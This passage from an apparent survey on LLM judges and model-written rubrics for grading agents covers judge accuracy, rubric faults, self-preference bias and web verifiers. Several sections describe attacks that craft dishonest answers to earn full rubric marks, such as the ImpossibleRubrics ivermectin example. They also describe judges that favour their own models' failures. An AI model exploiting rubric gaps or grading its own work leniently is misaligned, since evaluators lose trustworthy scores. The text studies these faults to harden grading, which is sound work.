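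The coding traces are probably harder to grade because they are much longer, averaging 49,400 tokens against 7,100 for the reports, and because the evidence is scattered among edits, failed attempts and repairs. But judges also make mistakes on very short texts. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash check students' chemistry answers, which average about 120 words, against yes-or-no criteria. It was right on 78.0% of 819 verdicts, and on 80.7% when given five graded examples.

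Peng and colleagues found two typical errors by judges. The first is accepting partial evidence. In one case, a criterion required the coding agent to combine similar tests into parameterized ones. GPT-5.4 passed the run because it saw some parameterized tests, but it overlooked other tests that were still repetitive. The second is adding requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described GitHub's filter for code matching public sources because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. Judges can also substitute their own rule. When a criterion required output in Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a run in English because the user had written in English.

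The three leading judges mostly made different errors, which overlapped by an average of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding traces. This suggests that a panel of different models could correct many mistakes, but the study only tested repeated votes by the same model. The majority of three independent votes is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the probability that a single vote is right. This gives 0.90 for p = 0.8 but 0.35 for p = 0.4, so voting makes a judge worse on criteria it usually gets wrong. Five votes improved accuracy on coding traces by up to 4.3 points. Nine votes lowered it by 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B, which was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria.

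Asking about several criteria in one call is riskier. It saves tokens, since checking six criteria on an average coding trace in separate calls means processing almost 300,000. On research reports, putting two to four criteria in a call had effects ranging from a 6.5-point loss in accuracy to a 2.3-point gain. On coding traces, all six models tested did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, and Kimi K2.6 lost 31 points with four. The exact losses are uncertain because these tests used a fifth of the benchmark, and that sample probably includes only about 30 unmet coding criteria. Still, the losses are large enough to justify separate calls for long traces.

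The judge's instructions also affect accuracy, but no wording suited every judge. When judges were told to pass a criterion only if the trace explicitly and completely satisfied it, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding traces rose by 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6's fell by 9.2.

Two benchmarks of agents that operate screens report good agreement between the judge and people on individual criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria in 100 traces, with a kappa of 0.89. Only one person labeled each trace, so we don't know how often people would have agreed with one another. Jang and colleagues report 92.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.79 on 120 traces, using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the judge. Their precision and recall imply that people marked about a quarter of the criteria as unmet and that the judge passed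 nearly one in five of those, so agents can receive many undeserved points even when overall agreement is 92.3%.

Under the minimum rule, wrongly failing one criterion is enough to fail a perfect run, but Jang and colleagues' judge rarely failed perfect runs. It passed 97% of them, and 96% of the individual criteria that people marked as met. If its mistakes were independent, it would pass a perfect run with six criteria only 78% of the time (0.96⁶). Most of the criteria it wrongly failed must have been in runs that had failed another criterion anyway, where the mistake didn't change the score.

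### Judges that inspect the environment

The trace from Luca's doesn't show whether the restaurant confirmed the request, but a judge with access to the user's inbox could check. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of access helps. They collected 516 traces from 155 tasks, which involve searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing PowerPoint, Word and Excel documents. For all but the search tasks, they replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could examine the files, database or document as the agent had left them.

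They then compared each model with and without tools, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the best judge without them, the stronger model Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1, but GPT-5-mini did not. Outside the search tasks, the judges gave one verdict on the whole run, so the gain could be different for a judge that checks separate criteria.

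A lenient judge can get a fairly high F1. Judging by the published error rates, 58 of the 129 traces from file tasks were successes, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 62. Without tools, both models scored only about 60. With tools, DeepSeek scored 72.6, almost entirely because it wrongly failed 9% of the successful runs instead of 30%. It passed about half of the unsuccessful runs either way. On searches that required several steps of research, it passed more of the incorrect items with tools (36%) than without them (21%).

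Shi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to judges that misread what a tool returned or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one file from each pair behind. The judge found all seven pairs and considered the correct reading of the task, but it passed the run because it thought the agent's reading was defensible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower on file tasks with tools (62.7) than without them (69.8). Letting DeepSeek take more steps in the environment improved its verdicts, but more reasoning did not reliably help either of the two main judges.

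Judges with tools can also abandon a conclusion they have checked. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026), a study of confirmation bias, compared the verdicts judges reached on their own with those they reached after seeing an opinion that contradicted their first answer. It tested four judges on five datasets with independent ground truth and took the majority of three verdicts each time. Up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong, depending on the model and the dataset. On four of the five datasets, the judges were more likely to start failing good work than to start passing bad work.

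In between 67% and 75% of these harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated much as before, reached the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the opinion. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking early or made up evidence. The Claude judges also changed more correct verdicts in runs where they took more steps, but the correlations were weak, at just over 0.2. Difficult cases probably take longer to check and are easier to get wrong, so this doesn't show that checking makes a judge less reliable.

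With a one-line instruction to rely on the evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 5% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones after seeing an earlier opinion, down from 18%. It also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts when the opinion was right, 12% instead of 30%. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing which bias they were testing for, so it might work less well elsewhere. They also argue against withholding all earlier opinions, because about a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation. A grading system can keep some of that benefit by letting the judge finish first, then comparing its verdict with any earlier review and sending disagreements to a person.

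## Can a model be trusted to set its own grading criteria?

A model can't be trusted to set its own grading criteria without checks. On one benchmark of hard cases, judges picked the better of two responses about 27 percentage points less often with model-written criteria than with human-written ones. That benchmark and nearly all the related research cover the grading of single responses, such as an answer to a question, rather than agent traces. The same faults appear in rubrics for agents, such as the phantom criteria that Rosset and colleagues found, but the size of the effect may differ. A request to an agent often includes details that are easy to check, like a date and a party size, which should help the rubric writer, but the writer has to guess what the website allows.

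### Model-written and human-written criteria compared

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human preference for one of the two. They favored pairs that could mislead a judge, for example because the worse response was much longer or better formatted. Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, most of which ended up with four to six items. Each judge then compared the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one. These are the results for five of the seven judges:

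| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The judges could apply good criteria but rarely came up with them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria, against 58.0% with its own full rubric. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32, when guessing would get 50%. The gap between human and model criteria is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, where the better response more often looks better too.

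Zhou and colleagues also compared human-written lists of criteria with lists that models wrote using five different methods. The model-written lists contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of their items matched no human criterion. The second range makes the models look worse than they are, because longer lists tend to have more unmatched items. One method wrote 15.4 criteria per task on average, so about two thirds of its items would have counted as unmatched even if it had covered five human criteria exactly once each. When the researchers rated how necessary a sample of criteria were, 17.9% of the model-written ones got the lowest rating, against 10.1% of the human ones, which is a real difference but much smaller than the share of unmatched items suggests. However, the length of the lists doesn't explain why they missed so many of the human criteria.

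A model-written rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the question alone. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 57.4% to 41.5%. Part of the drop might come from ties, since short checklists often give both responses the same score and leave the judge without a winner. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 54% and 71% on the four parts of JudgeBench for directly written rubrics, with a newer rubric writer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and half credit for ties. So the 42.9% shows what can happen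 with a weak method and an old model, and isn't typical of current ones.

Models apply their own criteria consistently, which can make the criteria look better than they are. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) describes a test, GER-Eval, in which five models wrote criteria for four kinds of text and scored samples with them, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. On summaries of biomedical papers, GPT-4o's two sets of scores agreed 92% of the time. But when several models applied the same model-written criteria to these summaries, their scores hardly agreed, with a reliability below 0.2, where 1 is perfect. For dialogue, reliability was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. There are no human scores for the model-written criteria, so Siro and colleagues used human-written criteria to compare models with people. GPT-4o's correlation with people was about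 0.8 on dialogue but only 0.14 on biomedical summaries, or 0.30 with examples.

Another approach is to measure how similar two rubrics are. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write criteria for research questions and for health questions from HealthBench, whose reference criteria were written by physicians. They then compared the model's criteria with the human ones, looking for each criterion's closest match in the other list. They counted a human criterion without a close match as missed, a model-written one without a close match as hallucinated, and two near-identical criteria in one list as redundant. The model's rubrics matched the human ones poorly when the model was given only the question, and better when it was also given human rubrics for similar questions. However, Qwen3-14B is a small model, and similarity depends heavily on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating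 Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that a combined measure of precision and recall fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when they counted two criteria as matching only if one logically implied the other.

Skalnes and colleagues took GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model edit each answer until it met every criterion in a model-written rubric. They then checked how many of the physicians' criteria that the original answer had missed were met after editing. Rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the best rubric writer, produced a net gain of 11%. For Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gain was not distinguishable from zero. When they instead edited answers to fail every model-written criterion, the answers stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had originally met.

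In the reverse test, editing answers to meet the physicians' criteria did little to raise their scores on the model-written rubrics, so the physicians' lists also lack much of what the models' lists include. Both kinds of list apparently cover the same basics but add different extras. For grading agents, this suggests that a low score on a model-written rubric is fairly good evidence that something is wrong, while a perfect score is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

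The gap can shrink if the rubric writer learns from labeled examples. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models describe what a good response looks like, when they should look for what separates a good response from a slightly worse one. Their method works as follows:

1. A model reads about 36,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses and proposes criteria that tell them apart. Software merges duplicates into a shared bank.
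2. A small network learns which criteria matter for which kind of prompt, along with a weight for each criterion.
3. For pairs that the system still gets wrong or barely right, a model writes a new response that is plausible but inferior, and then proposes criteria that would expose it.
4. Software removes criteria that contribute little. After three rounds the bank stays fixed.

For a new prompt, the network picks six criteria before the judge sees any response. The judge then compares responses a and b on each criterion, and the system adds up the results:

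margin = r₁w₁z₁ + r₂w₂z₂ + … + r₆w₆z₆

Here rᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the prompt, wᵢ is its learned weight, and zᵢ is positive if the criterion favors a and negative if it favors b. A positive margin means a wins. On RubricBench, this method scored 82.8%, compared with 59.0% for the same judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for human rubrics. It trailed human rubrics by more on safety questions, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

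This is a strong result, but applying the method to agents would take some work. It requires thousands of labeled pairs, and the pairs used for training came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the two sets still have similar kinds of tasks and human preferences. The judge also compares two responses side by side, whereas someone grading an agent's booking usually has one trace. And a shared bank of criteria doesn't include one about a terrace, only something like following the user's stated preferences.

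### Criteria that fail good runs

Model-written rubrics go wrong in a few recurring ways. For the table at Luca's, the faults might look like this:

| Fault | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented requirement | The agent must report the restaurant's address | False fail |
| Criterion too strict | The confirmation must show a booking number | False fail |
| Overlapping criteria | The date counts once in the form and again in the confirmation | One mistake costs double |
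| Omitted requirement | No criterion mentions the terrace | False pass |
| Criterion too loose | The agent "handles the booking appropriately" | False pass |
| Circular criterion | After seeing the agent book indoors, the model writes "books an available table" | False pass |

A requirement invented by the model can reverse the judge's verdict. In an example from RubricBench, a user asked for Java code that converts every possible SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, another kind of database. Covering every case isn't realistically possible, but the model-written rubric didn't account for this. It also required a particular library and programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. With that rubric, the judge preferred a partial converter presented as complete over a response that acknowledged the limits and handled a defined subset of queries, but with the human-written rubric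 the preference was reversed.

The filters described earlier remove criteria that have no basis in the request, but a strict filter also removes criteria for things the user took for granted. One RubricBench example is a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even though the request mentions neither. A filter that removes every unstated requirement would prevent some false fails but cause some false passes. It's safer to keep implied requirements and have someone check them.

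Excessive strictness is harder to spot because the criterion concerns something the user did want. In the sample from RubricBench, 12.8% of model-written criteria got the highest rating for rigidity, compared with 7.7% of human-written ones. The humans were also better at reserving strictness for what mattered. The correlation between rigidity and necessity was 0.31 for their criteria and 0.13 for the models' criteria. In the Luca's example, a run that got exactly the right table would lose points if the restaurant confirmed by text message without a booking number.

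One way to catch such criteria is to try the rubric on a run known to have succeeded and question every criterion the run fails. Shen and colleagues automated a similar check that doesn't require known successes. They discarded criteria on which responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, scored higher than responses from a stronger one, GPT-4o. This assumes that the stronger model's response is better, which is true on average but not for every task, so the filter could discard a criterion that correctly identifies the stronger model's mistake.

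Overlapping criteria distort the score even if each one is reasonable. For example, the first draft of the rubric for Luca's checked the date twice. If the date is worth 2 points out of 10 and is the only thing wrong, the agent scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Adding a second 2-point criterion for the date lowers the score to 8 out of 12, or 0.67.

Shen and colleagues give a statistical reason to care. Treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. If the votes lean toward the right answer on average, the chance of a wrong overall verdict is at most

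exp(−S² / 2V)

where S is the weighted sum of how strongly each criterion leans the right way, and V is the variance of the weighted total. Independent errors partly cancel, which keeps V small compared with S². Two copies of the same criterion make the same errors, so the second copy adds to the total without making it any more reliable. The remedy is to remove near-duplicates and reduce the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to move together.

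The full method, which also splits broad criteria into narrower ones, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%. The correlation-based weights contributed very little to that gain. With weights that the model assigned directly, accuracy was 72.4%, a difference of about three pairs out of 350. On a much larger set of human preferences, the difference was also about one point, 73.7% against 72.6%. Criteria in human-written rubrics overlap too. Skalnes and colleagues found overlap most often in the physicians' rubrics, where editing an answer to break one criterion it had met also broke another in 53% of cases.

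### How omissions set a floor under false passes

Someone reading the rubric can see an invented requirement but not a missing one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric covers only the capital. A loose criterion also lets errors through. In their other example, the rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition has to include, so an incorrect definition passes.

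A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out a requirement. Suppose an agent attempts 100 bookings like the one at Luca's, succeeding on 40 and failing on 60. In 15 of the failed runs, the only mistake is booking an indoor table when the terrace had room, and the rubric has no criterion about the terrace. A judge that applies the rubric perfectly will pass the 40 successes and these 15 failures. It therefore passes 25% of the failed runs and reports a success rate of 55% instead of 40%.

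To put this generally, let m be the share of failed runs that meet every criterion on the list. A perfect judge passes all of them, so its false-pass rate, as a share of failed runs, is m. A careless judge might fail some of them by accident. But if it relies only on the list, it can't tell them apart from successful runs that meet the same criteria, so it will wrongly fail those just as often. Therefore

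false-pass rate ≥ m × (1 − false-fail rate)

where the false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that the judge fails. With m = 0.25, a judge that wrongly fails 10% of the successes still passes at least 22.5% of the failures.

Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because the 15 indoor bookings score a perfect 1.0 and a successful run can at best tie with them. If the judge applies the list correctly, its AUC can therefore be at most 1 − m/2, or 0.875 in this example. Using a stronger judge, taking more votes or letting the judge inspect the website doesn't change these limits as long as the verdict depends only on the list.

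A judge can get below the floor by adding criteria that aren't on the list, as Rosset and colleagues' judge does for unforeseen side effects. But judges that add their own requirements also fail good runs. None of these studies measures m for agents. The missing human criteria in RubricBench suggest m could be large, but an omission only matters if agents get the omitted part wrong.

### Looking for gaps by attacking the rubric

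One way to find an omission in a rubric is to try to get full marks with bad work. Yang and colleagues automate this with a system called RubricArmor. An attacker writes a bad response meant to satisfy every criterion. If the response gets full marks and a separate model call confirms that it has a serious defect, a repair agent revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer agent finds the other valid criteria intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds. In the Luca's example, the attacker might describe a run that books an indoor table, and the repair agent would add a criterion requiring the terrace.

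Across nine sets of response pairs, accuracy averaged 70.1% with rubrics written directly from the query and 77.1% with RubricArmor, 3.1 points above the best competing method. Both parts of the attack seem to matter. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the system looked for weaknesses without writing any responses, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to beat the rubric.

The main limitation is that one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it fails to detect that a response is wrong, it can't confirm the defect, and the gap in the rubric remains. Using a different model as the attacker or quality judge might find more gaps. For agents, the attacker would also have to produce a believable trace, with pages and results from the environment, which is harder than writing an answer.

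*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares rubric writers by attacking the rubrics they produce. Its 169 tasks ask for an answer that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest response has to explain the problem. One task asks for a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no prevention trials and no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that the absence of trials meant the probability was zero. An attacker that gave this answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest response scored 36.

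Each task comes with a certificate, hidden from the rubric writer, that lists which claims the evidence allows and which it rules out. Claude Opus 5 writes an answer meant to exploit the rubric, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and an honest one, and Opus 5 checks the first answer against the certificate. A rubric counts as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, 8% of the rubrics by Opus 5 were exploited, compared with 10% to 11% of those by three versions of GPT-5.6 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. Better models seem to write rubrics that are harder to exploit, although Opus 5 also attacked and checked its own rubrics.

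These percentages depend on which model checks the certificates. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics written by Opus 5 for especially hard tasks, kept the attacks and scores the same, and changed only the checker. The exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker also sees the rubric, which an agent under test normally doesn't. The rates show that serious gaps remain in rubrics from the newest models tested, but they don't precisely measure how many rubrics are faulty or predict how often agents would benefit from the gaps.

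Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation somewhat. On the 45 hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. With so few tasks, the drops for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance.

Agents run into impossible tasks too. Suppose Luca's is closed on Fridays. An agent that books Saturday instead earns 8 of the 10 points on the frozen rubric, while one that opens the page, enters a party of four, discovers the problem and tells the user earns about 3. The rubric needs alternative criteria for this case that give credit for establishing that the booking is impossible and saying so.

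### Criteria fitted to the run

A model that sees the agent's trace before writing the rubric can mistake what the agent did for what the task required. For example, if the user asked for an outdoor table and the agent booked an indoor one, the model might write the criterion "books an available table", which sounds reasonable but lets the run pass. The grading is then circular, because the run helped set the standard it is judged by.

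Freezing the criteria before the run prevents this. It also means the criteria can't be chosen to fault a step in a run already known to have failed. This is why the RubricBench annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the responses. Sun and colleagues also choose theirs from the prompt alone. But a rubric can improve when its writer sees some attempts first. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 42.9% to 66.8% when the rubric writer first saw eight sample responses. Llama's rose from 41.5% to 56.0%, which was still slightly worse than its accuracy without a rubric.

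Siro and colleagues describe an earlier study which found that people developing an evaluation revise their criteria as they read outputs, a pattern named "criteria drift" in that study. Forbidding all revision would therefore waste what people learn from grading. It is better to show the rubric writer some pilot runs, ideally from several agents, revise the rubric, freeze it, and then grade only new runs. This lets the writer learn about typical mistakes without any run influencing the criteria used to grade it.

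Freezing a rubric also preserves its faults. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks. For 27 tasks, the attacker could exploit some of the six but not others. A team that freezes its first draft may keep an exploitable one, so it makes sense to write several, check where they disagree and try to exploit the best one before any graded run.

### One model as agent, rubric writer and judge

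Using one model as the agent, rubric writer and judge is convenient, but the model can repeat the same misunderstanding in each role. Suppose a user asks for a booking "next Friday", meaning Friday of next week, and the agent books this Friday. When the same model writes the rubric, it may put this Friday's date in the criteria, and as the judge it will then find that the date matches.

As a rough calculation, suppose the agent and the rubric writer each misread one request in ten, and each request can be misread in only one way. They would make the same mistake on about 1% of tasks if their errors were independent (0.1 × 0.1), and on 10% if they always misread the same requests. Two different models will fall in between, because they learn from much of the same text.

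Models also tend to be lenient with their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria that software can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a given test. For each judge, they looked at criteria that a response had truly failed, and compared how often the judge passed them in its own work and in the work of unrelated models:

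self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on its own failures / false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no bias. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. Some models showed no bias, and Qwen3 235B had a ratio of 0.8. On simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two were reliably above it.

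GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts right. It made so few mistakes about other models' code that a modest number about its own made its ratio huge. The ratio also doesn't show that a model recognizes and favors its own work, since a model that wrote faulty code because it misunderstood the problem will probably misunderstand it again as the judge. Either cause creates the same problem for someone relying on the score, because the model is most likely to miss its own failures.

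A model's bias toward its own answers is large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that this self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges did. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the panel was used as the ground truth and had its own biases. In all three datasets, the criteria came from people or existing tests. If the model had also written the criteria, they could have added to the bias by rewarding things the model usually does.

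The natural remedy for self-preference is to use an agent and a judge from different model families, because the bias extends to related models. A panel of judges also helps. When five judges from different families decided by majority vote on the simple instructions, accuracy stayed the same or rose, and self-preference fell but did not disappear. Panels work mainly because they include good judges, and family diversity matters less.

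When one model writes the rubric and another applies it, the judge may interpret a term like "coverage" differently from the writer, a drawback that these studies don't fully measure. In GER-Eval, models agreed fairly well when they applied another model's criteria for dialogue, but not when they applied its criteria for biomedical summaries. Criteria written for another model to apply therefore need to state the facts to check, for example that the confirmation is for Friday at 7 p.m. on the terrace.

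Checking each criterion in a separate call involves a smaller trade-off. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when the judge checked one criterion at a time than when it checked them all together. But checking them together makes each verdict depend on the other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which only a third of samples kept all their verdicts when the surrounding criteria changed. That result and the large losses Peng and colleagues reported on long coding traces favor separate calls, preferably to a model that didn't do the task.

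### What human review can add

The evidence for human-written criteria is much stronger than the evidence for human review of model-written ones. In RubricBench, two people and a senior reviewer produced every list, which takes far more work than having someone read a draft. None of these studies measures the benefit of a quick review on its own. In RubricBench, CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria that people have chosen, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, against 26% to 48% for the other four methods. A little human input therefore seems to help, but many criteria are still missing.

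Qin and colleagues report that attackers exploited none of 45 rubrics based on their certificates, which a model drafts and a person then inspects and corrects. This is limited evidence for review because the result is partly true by construction. The same certificates determine which answers count as dishonest, so an answer that satisfies such a rubric will usually satisfy the checker too.

Human reviewers make mistakes as well. An early certificate for a question about vitamin D accepted the answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality, when the evidence was too weak to say either way. The researchers noticed and corrected this only during a trial. A reviewer who sees only the model's list may also approve it because every item looks sensible, and not notice that a requirement is missing. Reviewers would probably do better to read the request first, write down what the user must end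 up with, and then compare that with the model's list. A company that tests 500 similar bookings could cover most of the requirements with one careful review of a shared template, and then quickly check the details that differ.

The reviewer should also mark which criteria are essential. In one RubricBench example, the human rubric required the name of a real professional quarterback, and neither response gave one. The judge found that both failed this requirement but still picked the response that met four of the five criteria. A gate on that criterion, like the ones described for Luca's, would have failed both responses.

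## Do rubric scores identify successful runs on the web, computers and phones?

On the web, the most thoroughly tested verifier that writes its own rubrics passes few failed runs, but it also rejects between a third and three fifths of successful ones, depending on which human labels it is compared with. Its verdict on success is separate from its rubric score, which measures how well the agent carried out the steps. On phones and desktop computers, the evidence is mixed, and some judges that check runs against a model-written list of sub-goals do worse than a judge that decides directly from the screenshots.

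### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

The web verifier is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase published in April 2026. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, with the repairs for phantom, overlapping and conditional criteria described earlier. The verifier then works through the trace:

1. It scores the rubric using only the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
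2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each. Later screenshots win ties because they show the more recent state.
3. It extracts evidence from those screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply, and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that the pages contradict.
4. It scores the rubric again with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot wins.
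5. It looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate.
6. In a separate call, it decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Scoring twice is meant to expose made-up claims, because a judge that sees the screenshots from the start may supply evidence the agent never had. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%, and the verifier caught the difference. The verifier also penalizes claims with no basis in the trace and conclusions drawn from an incomplete search, such as naming the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. It does allow an agent to report that a business has no online booking if none of the pages the agent viewed offered any.

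The rubric score is compared with human judgments of process, and only the yes-or-no answer from step 6 is compared with human judgments of success. If the user hasn't given permission to complete a transaction, such as a booking or purchase, an agent that stops just before the final click counts as successful. An agent that fills in the form at Luca's and asks before submitting it could pass before the table is booked.

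### Earlier judges and the comparison with people

Rosset and colleagues compare their verifier with two older web judges, neither of which uses a scored rubric. The judge from WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on live websites, reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. The other, WebJudge, works from key points in the task. Both matched human judgments well when they were introduced. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks (kappa 0.70), as well as people agreed with one another. In a later comparison, agreement with people was 85.7% for WebJudge and 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

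AgentRewardBench, a broader test by Lù and colleagues in 2025, had less encouraging results. It has expert labels for 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. No judge it tested had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The expert labels are also open to dispute. An annotator on Rosset's team reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labeled successful and found that 8 were failures under the team's own guidelines. In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose a screenshot from a phone.

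For the new comparison, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labeled 140 runs on a Microsoft benchmark called WebTailBench, and outside annotators labeled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, the 300 live-web tasks that Xue and colleagues had used. The agent was always Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. These are the results for outcome, with false passes as a share of failed runs and false fails as a share of successful ones:

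| Judge | Model | Kappa, 140 runs | False passes | False fails | Kappa, 106 runs | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o (original) | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini (original) | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
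| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the fewest false passes on both sets. But the 140 runs aren't an independent test, because the team also used them to develop the verifier. Over three weeks and 32 experiments, the lead author revised the prompts and checked how the changes affected agreement with these labels. The set is also small. The published error rates imply that it contains 59 failed runs, and even a verifier that passed none of them could still have a true false-pass rate of about 5%.

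The 106 runs are a better test because they come from another benchmark and were labelled by other annotators. Only 17 of them succeeded according to the labels used in the table, so even a low false-pass rate means that many of the runs the verifier passed were failures. It passed about 12 of the 17 successes and about 7 of the 89 failures, so more than a third of the runs it passed had failed. In AgentRewardBench, where 27% of the runs succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of about 76%, somewhat higher than that of the judges tested there.

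### Three kappas for the same 106 runs

Rosset and colleagues report outcome kappas of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.63 for the 106 runs in their main comparison. The values differ mostly because of the human labels. Two annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw the verdict and its reasoning and said whether they agreed. The 0.39 is based on their initial labels, while the 0.58 and 0.63 are based on the labels they gave after seeing the verdict. The 0.58 is also an average over three runs of the verifier.

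The published rates for the two stages imply these counts:

| | Blind labels | Informed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Runs labeled successful | 29 | 17 |
| Successful runs that the verifier passed | 11 | 11 |
| False fails | 18 (62%) | 6 (35%) |
| False passes | 4 (5%) | 4 (4%) |
| Agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The verifier passed 15 runs in both cases. Its agreement with people rose because individual annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments. They changed 31 from success to failure after the verifier had reported a failure, and only one change went against the verifier's judgment.

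Many of these changes were probably right, because the blind labels contained oversights. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent had set the filters correctly, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the annotator had accepted the agent's list of services at a UPS location because they sounded plausible, although none of the pages mentioned them. But the annotators saw only an argument for the verifier's verdict, and some may have deferred to it. The verifier's true agreement with careful people probably lies between 0.39 and 0.63. Asking new annotators to judge the disputed runs after reading an argument for each side would narrow that range.

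Even the blind stage wasn't fully independent of the verifier. The annotators saw the verifier's rubric, though not its scores, so they could miss the same things the rubric left out.

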